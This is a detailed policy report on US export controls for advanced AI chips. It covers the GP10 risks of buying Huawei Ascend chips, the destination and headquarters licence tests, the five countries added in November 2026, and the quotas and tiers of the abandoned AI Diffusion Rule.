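The head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business told Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, that the company was studying whether to deploy the chips there, but gave no date. By late September, Huawei had put its global AI chip launch on hold because it could not meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

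### What a buyer risks under General Prohibition 10

A host that finds a willing Chinese seller may still break US law by buying or using the chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item knowing that someone has broken the EAR in connection with it. A person who does so can be liable even if someone else committed the original violation.

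On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS applied this prohibition to Chinese chips in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). BIS reasons that a Chinese-designed chip that exceeds the 3A090 thresholds is probably subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule. The designer would then have needed a US licence to send the design to a foundry, and the foundry would have needed another to send back the finished chips. A licence could also be required if certain companies on the Entity List were involved. Because BIS generally does not grant such licences for China, someone has probably broken the law before the chip reaches its first customer.

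The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. The later 950 is also well above the main threshold. A buyer is supposed to ask its supplier for proof that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design and the delivery of the chips. Huawei is unlikely to have such proof. The only stated exemption is for someone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do.

Penalties can include fines, prison and loss of access to US goods. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* advises that the guidance amounts to a prohibition for non-US companies as well, and that none of the licence exceptions for advanced chips applies. In the Egyptian case, the bank financing the data centre and the contractor maintaining it could be exposed to these penalties, along with the government using it.

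After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of US rules, so that no company servicing them could plead ignorance. Peter Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, compares the chip guidance to that list in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025). He says BIS officials have told companies that they read the prohibition very broadly and would apply it to a firm that supplies a part for someone else's Ascend server or updates software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since such a firm arguably never uses or services the chip itself.

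The Commerce Department's press statement originally went further than the guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days, The Japan Times reported, the department changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The revised wording leaves room for a buyer to show that BIS had authorised the chip, or that the buyer had no reason to suspect a breach, although the guidance makes ignorance hard to claim.

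China's commerce ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory despite its new wording, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone who enforced the US restrictions, according to *Tensions flare between the US and China over Huawei's AI chips*. Companies that operate in both countries could again face contradictory orders.

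In practice, the risk depends on what the buyer could lose. An operator with many Nvidia servers depends on US supplies, but a ministry that the US has already refused has much less to lose, so each refusal makes the guidance a weaker deterrent.

### Does refusing US chips send hosts to China?

Critics say the controls leave a gap in the market for Chinese suppliers to fill. Nvidia was already warning of this in May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the Malaysian speech as a justification for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a substitute at first has to meet only a customer's immediate needs, and that the customer's money and experience then help to improve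 it.

Defenders of the controls reply that China has too few chips to fill any gap the controls leave. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. But even that increase is far out of reach for now, since Epoch expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM.

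The export record so far supports the defenders. After more than a year of sales pitches, Huawei had no confirmed foreign sale, and it was holding back because it was short of chips. The long-run argument is also weak while that shortage lasts. Huawei can already sell everything it makes to DeepSeek, ByteDance and other demanding customers in China, and selling to an Egyptian ministry would add little to what it earns or learns from them. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its competitors were gaining customers and developers because of export restrictions, but it was referring to its near-exclusion from the Chinese market.

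Malaysia does not show that refusal drives countries to Huawei either. When Teo gave her speech, BIS had just announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and shipments to Malaysia needed no US licence based on the destination. That was still true in September 2026, when the government was again considering Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports*. A country that can buy US chips may still want a second supplier because of price or politics. Egypt fits the vacuum argument better, because sending chips there has required a US licence since October 2023 and a licence for a military data centre would be hard to get.

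National totals can mislead, however, when the buyer is small. Egypt's 2,008 chips are just over 0.1% of Huawei's output for 2026. If Beijing wanted a foreign showcase, Huawei could supply several such projects without Chinese customers noticing. A country that wants a large training site has no Chinese option at present, but one that wants a few thousand chips for public services might get them as a political favour.

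The supply of Chinese chips could also grow. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei's output would be more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026, and China might have chips to spare. Sales of American chips to China could free up Huawei's Ascend chips for export sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that large sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would help it build competing data centres around the world.

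For now, a Huawei offer may be more useful to a host country in negotiations than as a source of computing power. The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* reports that the US government responded to Huawei's bid by putting together a counteroffer.

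## Which countries and which owners need a licence

Egypt has needed a US licence for advanced AI chips since 2023 and Malaysia since November 2026, while Uruguay still needs none. These requirements depend on the country where the chips will end up (the destination test). A separate headquarters test depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Montevideo needs a licence even though other Uruguayan companies do not.

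Either test is enough to create a licence requirement, so a seller has to check both. The seller also has to check the Entity List, whatever the results of the two tests.

### Where the chips are going

The first controls, in October 2022, required licences only for China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau a few months later. In August 2023 the US government wrote to Nvidia and AMD that they would also need licences for some customers in the Middle East. That October BIS extended the requirement to every country in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6.

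The licence requirement covered all six Gulf monarchies, Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan because they were in Group D:4. It also covered Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and Vietnam, among others, because they were in D:1. BIS had drawn up both lists for other purposes, and much of D:1 dates from the Cold War. A country could therefore need a licence for AI chips even if no one had accused it of passing them to China.

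The exception for A:5 and A:6 mattered most to Israel. A:6 is a short list of partners that BIS trusts somewhat less than the allies in A:5. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so an Israeli company could keep buying H100s without a licence, while a Jordanian one could not. Singapore is also in A:6, but in 2023 it did not need the exception because, like Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, it was in none of the three D groups.

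The destination test applied regardless of who owned the data centre. Microsoft needed a licence to put Nvidia's chips in its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates, just as an Emirati company did.

In April 2024 BIS made weaker chips easier to buy by creating a licence exception for D:1 and D:4 destinations. The exception covers the data centre chips in 3A090.b and powerful chips not meant for data centres, such as Nvidia's best gaming cards. A university in Georgia could build a small research cluster from gaming cards without applying to Washington for a licence, but it could not use the exception to buy H100s.

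The new requirement was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to the company's main data centre chips. Buyers in the Gulf who had counted on the remaining three and a half weeks to take delivery lost that time.

### Who is buying them

The same rule introduced a headquarters test, which requires a licence for a buyer anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists the test among the measures against circumvention. Before the rule took effect, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could have a subsidiary in Singapore buy them and run them there.

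Suppose an Icelandic data centre company belongs to a holding company in Luxembourg, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. The ultimate parent is Chinese, so a seller needs a licence to send the Icelandic company an H100, even though its immediate owner is in Luxembourg.

If a Chinese fund owns 20% of the Icelandic company and an Icelandic family owns the rest, the stake alone does not trigger the headquarters test, because the fund is not the parent. The suspended Entity List rule, by contrast, adds up the shares that listed companies hold. The headquarters test also hardly reaches a Chinese company that moves its head office to Singapore and leaves no parent behind in China, because on paper the company is then Singaporean.

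The owner test covers fewer countries than the destination test, because it leaves out D:1 and D:4. An Emirati company needs a licence to install H100s in Abu Dhabi but not in Iceland. A Nicaraguan company would need one in both places, because Nicaragua has been in D:5 since 2024. For a Gulf firm that does not mind where its chips are, buying for a site abroad can be much simpler than buying for one at home.

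### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a, from the EAR's section on particular end users to its section on destinations. There the test became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. The rule would also have capped chip volumes for most countries. Four months after issuing the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, but it did not say clearly whether the older test still applied.

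In August 2025, lawyers could have disagreed about whether a seller needed a licence to ship the strongest AI chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary. Malaysia was not yet on the destination list, so only the headquarters test could require one. One lawyer might say that this test now existed only as part of a worldwide requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. Another might say that the promise covered only what the AI Diffusion Rule had added, and that the headquarters test was older. The weaker chips in 3A090.b were not in doubt, because the rule had left their headquarters test in place.

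BIS had also promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule that could have settled the matter, but it had not issued one as of June 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

By then BIS had taken the second lawyer's view. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 states that the headquarters test never lapsed and applies to every destination outside the United States. The promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement covers only buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance closed an ambiguity. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* warns that the enforcement pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed, and that a seller cannot rely on the buyer's location, even in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

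BIS's reading fits the history of the test, but a company had to piece that history together from two long rules and a press release. If BIS is right that the test never lapsed, anyone who sold 3A090.a chips to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence during that year broke the rules. The guidance directs sellers to voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation and can usually expect a lower penalty.

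BIS was less strict with data centres. "Bona fide" operators that otherwise comply with the EAR may keep using, storing and servicing the chips they have "until further notice". A Chinese-owned data centre therefore did not have to close in June 2026, but its host country received no lasting assurance that it could stay open.

### Five more destinations

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destination test, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The administration had already been preparing a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025.

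The requirement covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. A Malaysian operator that bought H100s in 2025 can keep running them, but it now needs a licence to sell them to another Malaysian company. Morrison Foerster mention a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already en route. Companies and governments can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

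The same rule restored the older destination list as a separate requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 into its worldwide requirement, and BIS kept requiring licences for those groups until the list was restored. In practice nothing changed for Saudi Arabia or Kazakhstan, but the licence requirement for them no longer depends on a partly suspended rule.

BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). This is better for a buyer than a presumption of denial, but it makes the result hard to predict. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can all examine an application, and any of them that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a higher committee. The regulations give the agencies 90 days to settle an application or refer it to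 the President, not counting time spent inspecting the buyer's premises or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government. A licence normally lasts four years, so one application can cover a data centre that takes deliveries in stages.

The Secretary of Commerce may also add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. These can be in any region, whatever their lettered group. If smugglers shift their orders from Malaysia to the Philippines, for example, the Secretary could add the Philippines.

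### The exemption for American companies

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence, provided the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that these companies must file monthly reports, but the law firm Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, meaning whoever sends the chips. Morrison Foerster is more likely to be right, because the EAR usually place such duties on the sender. When Amazon moves its own servers to Singapore, it may be both sender and recipient.

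The exemption makes some sense as a measure against smuggling. A US court can seize an American cloud company's assets and summon its executives, and the company would lose far more from a scandal than it could earn by passing on a few thousand chips. The same is true of many European and Japanese companies, but they do not qualify. A British cloud company with a clean record needs a licence to install chips in Johor, while an American competitor there only has to make sure that the reports are filed. An exemption for companies from A:5 countries would have dealt with much the same risk without giving American companies this advantage.

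The rule is less clear when the owner and the user are different companies. According to EconoTimes, the American company has to be the "ultimate consignee or end user". The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that finally receives the goods. Suppose a Malaysian company buys the servers and rents all of them to Microsoft. If Microsoft counts as the end user, the shipment might be exempt. But BIS has long treated rented computing as a service, which suggests that the end user of the hardware is the company that runs it. The Malaysian company would be wise to ask BIS before ordering, since most of its business case may depend on the answer.

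The exemption removes only the licence requirement based on destination. For example, an American company in Singapore that rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer may still need a licence under the new control on remote access.

Local companies in the five countries can still use the chips. A Thai bank, for example, can rent H100s from an American cloud company in Bangkok without applying to BIS. But Thai firms now need a licence to buy the chips themselves.

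### The same order in five countries

To see how the two tests work, suppose a buyer wants 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to about 12,500 H100s. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, that is an investment of roughly $400 million. The buyer is either a locally owned firm or a large American cloud company, and neither has Chinese customers. "Mid-2025" means after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

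| Destination | Local firm, mid-2025 | Local firm, December 2026 | US cloud company, mid-2025 | US cloud company, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Switzerland | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Singapore | No licence | Licence | No licence | No licence if the shipments are reported |
| Armenia | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |
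| United Arab Emirates | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Iceland and Switzerland are both in Group A:5 and have the same entry in every column. They would have fared much worse under the AI Diffusion Rule, which put both in the middle tier, where countries faced caps.

Whether a buyer in Singapore needs a licence now depends on who owns it. In mid-2025 a Singaporean firm and an American one could order on the same terms. Now the Singaporean firm has to apply for a licence and wait, while the American firm can order at once. Customers who need computing power soon will probably go to the American firm, even if BIS eventually approves the Singaporean firm's application.

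The exemption for American owners applies only to the five new destinations, not to Armenia or the United Arab Emirates. As a result, an American company can send chips to Singapore more easily than to Armenia, even though BIS says Singapore presents a higher-than-normal risk of diversion and Armenia is on an older list for other reasons.

Other buyers would change the results. An order from a Chinese company's subsidiary would need a licence in all five countries at both dates, although in mid-2025 some sellers might have doubted this for Iceland, Switzerland and Singapore. An Emirati company's order for Iceland would need none. A Singaporean company could also still buy for Iceland without a licence, because the new requirement applies to chips going to Singapore, not to Singaporean companies elsewhere.

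### How Washington chose the five

The rule's opening pages use two different standards for the five countries. The summary refers to a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, while the background section refers to an "unacceptable" one. A risk can be higher than normal and still be acceptable, particularly in a port that handles a large share of the world's electronics. A government that wants to get off the list needs to know which standard applies so that it knows how far the risk would have to fall.

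*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), published by the small news site Bureaucracy Times, criticises the rule for giving no country-by-country account of the evidence. The article also points out that the rule does not establish how much of the problem new licences would solve and how much BIS could solve by enforcing the old rules better. It argues that Singapore's role as a regional technology distributor and the large electronics industries in Malaysia and Thailand do not show that any of these countries tolerates smuggling.

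Prosecutors have brought cases involving Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so some public evidence supports choosing those three. The choice of Indonesia and Brazil is harder for an outsider to judge. The government may have evidence that it cannot publish without harming an investigation. That would explain its silence, but the silence leaves the Brazilian government with nothing specific to answer or fix.

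BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, so the five governments had no formal chance to contest their selection. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. The BIS officials who handle licence applications and inspect buyers abroad would normally be best placed to compare countries' records. Their agency's absence from the drafting makes it more important to explain the choice of countries, though it does not prove that the choice was wrong.

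There is still a reasonable argument for the list. The headquarters test can fail when a front company has a real office in Singapore and no visible parent in China. A destination requirement covers that company without anyone having to prove who controls it, because every local buyer has to apply for a licence. The drawback is that honest buyers have to apply too.

### Easier review for China, and priority for American buyers

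While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was tightening the rules for third countries, it relaxed its review policy for some sales to China. In January 2026, it introduced case-by-case review for China and Macau, covering chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, qualifies. The GB200's TPP of about 40,000 is too high.

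A Chinese company in Shanghai and a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore both apply for H200s and have their applications reviewed case by case, but their chances are not equal. Applications for China must meet conditions including an independent test of the chips in the United States and a cap on total sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The Malaysian company can also apply for a GB200 without a presumption of denial. Even so, a Malaysian buyer that needed no licence until November might resent having its H200 application reviewed case by case, like a Chinese company's.

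The January policy also requires the exporter to certify that there is enough supply for US customers. A similar idea had just failed in Congress. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chip companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Supporters argued that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait while scarce chips went to a rival. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others. The Senate passed the proposal in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December.

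For most host countries, the act would have changed little directly, because it was aimed at sales to China. It might have helped them a little by leaving more chips for everyone else. A broader law that put American buyers ahead of all foreign ones could make Iceland wait for its 5,000 chips whenever supply was short, even if it needed no licence. In November 2026 members of Congress were pushing to add several export control measures to the next defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

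## The AI Diffusion Rule: limits on the number of chips per country

The licence requirements in force today depend on where the chips are going and who owns the buyer. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could obtain by the end of 2027. No other US rule has set national quotas for AI chips.

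Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas never stopped a shipment. They are still the most detailed public record of how much computing power the US government was prepared to let a small state have, and on what terms.

### Three tiers

The rule required a licence to send the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a, to any buyer in the world. BIS then relaxed that requirement for some countries more than for others, which produced three tiers:

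| Tier | Members | Small states among them | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway | No licence and no cap for companies based in the tier |
| Middle | Every country not in the other two tiers | Estonia, Iceland, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal, Singapore, Switzerland, Uruguay | Limits on quantity |
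| Bottom | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Cambodia, Cyprus, Nicaragua | Presumption of denial |

The other twelve allies in the top tier were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The top tier excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and its firms had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. BIS placed Switzerland in the middle tier, with the same quota as Yemen, but did not say which criterion Switzerland or Poland failed to meet. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, suggests that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. He also points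 to Switzerland's neutrality and to a suspicion that chips might leak through South-East Asia and Eastern Europe.

A company based outside the top tier needed a licence even for a site inside it. A Swiss company buying chips for a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed one, although BIS would have presumed approval. Top-tier buyers also had to certify that they would not transfer the chips to companies based outside the tier, and they could not rent such companies enough computing power to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A German cloud company would therefore have had to ask BIS before renting a very large cluster to a Polish developer.

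### How a middle-tier buyer could get chips

**Ordinary licences.** Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives the figure that most commentators used:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} = 50{,}000 \text{ H100s}$$

BIS would have reviewed each application with a presumption of approval until the country reached its allocation, and refused applications after that. The allocation would have limited the number of chips installed in the country, excluding those that arrived before 2025 and those that had failed or left the country.

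A buyer could not reserve part of a country's allocation for later, because an application had to include a firm purchase order and a licence would normally have lasted only a year. The rule also gave the host government no say over who used the allocation, so a Singaporean data centre company could have used up Uruguay's 50,000 chips before any Uruguayan company applied.

The quota was the same for every country. It would have allowed Iceland one H100 for every eight inhabitants, and India one for every 29,000. The quota equals about 20,000 GB200s, which need about 44 MW of IT power. Many small states could not have used their full quota by 2027.

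**Small orders.** A licence exception let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using the country's allocation. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate. BIS counted all the companies under one ultimate parent as a single buyer, so a firm could not multiply its limit by setting up subsidiaries.

The exception covered only chips that came directly from an exporter or re-exporter. It excluded sales through distributors and transfers within a country, which would have been inconvenient for a university in a small market that buys its servers from a local dealer. Companies from the top tier had some extra flexibility. For example, if a French company owned servers that an Estonian university ran, it could count them against the university's limit instead of its own.

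**National validated end users.** A validated end user is a data centre operator that BIS has approved in advance, so that its suppliers need no licence for each shipment. The rule created a national version for companies based anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. In return for strict security measures, an approved company could build up to a ceiling that rose over time:

| Period | Ceiling per company in each country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
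|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Chips installed by approved companies did not count towards the country's allocation, and the rule did not limit how many companies could win approval in one country. Three approved companies together could have installed 960,000 H100-equivalents in Portugal by 2027. The 50,000 figure usually described as each country's cap applied only to chips imported under ordinary licences.

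Approval would have been the difficult part. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would have reviewed the applicant, including its dealings with governments and armed forces in D:5 countries. Harithas expected companies from middle-tier countries to find this harder than the big American cloud companies, which already had much of the necessary security and compliance staff. Many middle-tier companies also used Chinese networking equipment that they would have had to justify or replace.

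**Universal validated end users.** Companies based in the top tier could apply for a single approval to build data centres anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. They had no ceiling in chips but had to respect three ratios, which BIS applied to all the AI computing power that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

- no more than 25% outside the top tier
- no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier
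- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

A company that owned 1 million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 70,000 of them in each of Malaysia, Brazil and Poland, and another 40,000 in other middle-tier countries. It would have had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes partnering with such a company as a way for a middle-tier country to get around its cap.

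The rule was unclear about how to treat a top-tier company that applied for an ordinary licence without such approval. If a Dutch company wanted chips for a site in Uruguay, one paragraph gave it a presumption of approval because the company was Dutch, but the next applied the quota because the chips were going to Uruguay. BIS never had to say which paragraph took precedence.

BIS could as much as double a country's allocation, to about 100,000 H100s, under an agreement in which the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The State and Commerce Departments would have led the negotiations. A company could also start the process by giving BIS the names of suitable officials in its own country. BIS listed no countries with such an agreement when it published the rule. According to Rhodium Group, no agreement could have moved a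 country into the top tier.

### A state that wants 100,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose Uruguay had wanted a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, twice its allocation. The site would have needed about 40,000 GB200s, which would have cost about $3.2 billion at Colossus 2's costs, and about 88 MW of IT power.

| Route | Most it could provide by the end of 2026 (H100-equivalents) | What Washington had to agree to | Who would own the chips |
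|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 for the whole country | Each order | The state or any company outside D:5 and Macau |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement between governments | 100,000 for the whole country | The agreement and each order | The same |
| Small orders | 3,400 per owner over two years | Nothing, if the sellers notified BIS | Many unrelated owners |
| National validated end user | 270,000 per company | The company | The approved company, possibly Uruguayan |
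| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's total | The company | An American or other top-tier company |

An agreement between governments would have allowed exactly enough chips for the project, but only if nobody else in Uruguay had used the allocation. If a bank had licensed 2,000 H100s, the project would have been 2,000 short. Once the site was full, other Uruguayan buyers would have had to rely on small orders or approved operators until 2028.

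Small orders could not realistically have supplied a site of this size, because about 30 unrelated buyers would each have had to order the maximum in both years. Ministries and state companies might well have counted as one buyer, since they have the same ultimate owner.

National validated end user status was the best option for a government that wanted a local organization to hold the chips. Uruguay's state telephone company, for example, could have applied, and from the last quarter of 2025 the cap would have been high enough for all the chips Uruguay wanted. If the United States had rejected the application, Uruguay could have obtained only half of them.

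The last route would have suited a government that mainly wanted to host a large data centre. But 100,000 is 7% of about 1.43 million, so a single company would have needed more computing power in total than Colossus 2 has now. Few companies are that large, and each would have had to consider more than a hundred other middle-tier countries besides Uruguay when dividing up its 25%. Alternatively, two smaller companies could have shared the project.

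The site could still have been built under the rule, but only if the US government trusted either Uruguay's government or a particular company, and the easiest company to trust would usually have been American. BIS abandoned the rule before the system was running, so how freely it would have given approvals is unknown.

### The reasoning behind the quotas

BIS had based its earlier controls on the view that even a small number of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. To justify limiting sales to countries such as Portugal and Uruguay, it argued instead that a few hundred chips there did no harm, but that a cluster large enough to train a frontier model was a risk almost anywhere.

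The argument for the limits was that the most capable models might help people build biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. A model's capability depends heavily on how much computation is used to train it, and a very large training run takes thousands of chips several months. A government that controls where large clusters of chips are located can therefore influence where such models are developed. Export officials can also count chips, whereas a thief can copy a finished model in moments.

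BIS set the ceilings for national validated end users about 12 months behind the clusters it expected leading developers to need. Its forecast for 2026 was good. In November, Colossus 2 had about four times the ceiling of 270,000. The size of the largest cluster was doubling every seven months, so the ceiling was about 14 months behind. But the ceiling would have risen only to 320,000 in 2027 and stayed there all year. If the largest cluster keeps doubling in size at that pace, an approved company would have been about two years behind by the end of 2027.

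The country allocation was meant to allow training of any model short of the frontier, but it was large enough for a frontier model too. At 40% of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months, and BIS regarded a model of that size as dangerous enough to control. The allocation would have kept a country from training such models only if the chips had been divided among different owners.

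The rule controlled the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, except published weights and any model less capable than the best published one. A company based outside the top tier would have faced a presumption of denial for the weights that were covered. The control extended to models trained abroad on US-controlled chips, so a Uruguayan company that trained a frontier model in Montevideo would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Buenos Aires. Customers anywhere could still have used the models over the internet.

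The rule also had economic motives. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned against moving AI offshore and argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The ratios for cloud companies would have directly served this purpose by keeping at least half of each American company's computing power in the United States.

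The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It argued that Chinese companies were setting up shell companies in third countries faster than US officials could identify them, and that a worldwide licence requirement would close many of the Chinese companies' options at once. It also expected chips and power equipment to be too scarce to build data centres on a large scale both in the United States and abroad, and feared that foreign subsidies would draw the data centres away from the United States. Anthropic had an interest in the rule, because chips that could not go to Malaysia might have become available to American developers.

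Unlike buyer screening, quotas work even when officials cannot tell an honest buyer from a front company. If a country can receive only 50,000 H100s under licence in three years, no more than 50,000 licensed chips can leak from it. Harithas says the aim was to reduce the surplus of chips that could reach China. But the exception for small orders weakened this protection, because each new shell company with a different owner could buy 1,700 H100s a year. Anthropic asked BIS to lower the threshold for this reason.

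### The objections

On the day the White House announced the rule, MeriTalk reported that industry executives expected it to derail AI progress and stifle American innovation. Ned Finkle, a vice president of Nvidia, complained that it would control technology already found in gaming computers. That was largely wrong, because BIS had widened an existing exception so that powerful chips not meant for data centres could go to any country except Macau and those in group D:5. Nvidia had a better argument about its market, since many governments had just begun to plan national AI data centres and the rule would have limited how much they could buy.

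Oracle, an American cloud company, attacked the rule before it came out. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck argued that BIS was about to regulate ordinary commercial cloud computing and would drive excluded countries to Chinese suppliers. The 7% limit was also a practical problem for Oracle, which had announced an investment of more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia three months earlier. A company with less total computing power than Amazon or Microsoft reaches 7% with a much smaller data centre.

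The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short run, and even Harithas, a critic of the rule, doubts that Huawei could soon have replaced Nvidia. He is more worried that middle-tier countries might slowly have built modest AI industries of their own to reduce their dependence on Washington. They would also have had a reason to publish their models' weights, because publishing them removed the US control, and Chinese developers already led in open models. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) likewise predicted that a two-tier order would produce the opposite of what the United States intended.

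The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU countries differently. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limits. The EU is supposed to be a single market, but under the rule a German company would have needed US permission to sell its used AI servers to a Polish one.

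Poland's government also protested. Poland is a NATO member on the alliance's eastern border, and Harithas expected it and the Baltic states to bitterly resent being placed in the middle tier. The rule was also stricter for Israel and Switzerland, where companies had been able to buy any number of H100s without a licence.

Supporters could answer that a military ally is not necessarily good at stopping smugglers. A Polish company also had several ways to get more chips, and American companies could still build there. But if Poland's export controls were the problem, BIS could have told it what to fix and what it would gain. The rule offered at most a doubled allocation. Even Anthropic recommended letting countries with strong security and export controls move up a tier.

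Defenders also argued more generally that the limits would have affected hardly anyone. More than half of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the top tier as a whole, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Harithas cites, so the ratios roughly matched the existing distribution. Harithas replies that Malaysia was on course to become the third-largest data centre country by 2026, and that India, Indonesia, Singapore and the Gulf states also had plans that depended on buying more chips. He adds that forbidding a country to enter the AI race is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win.

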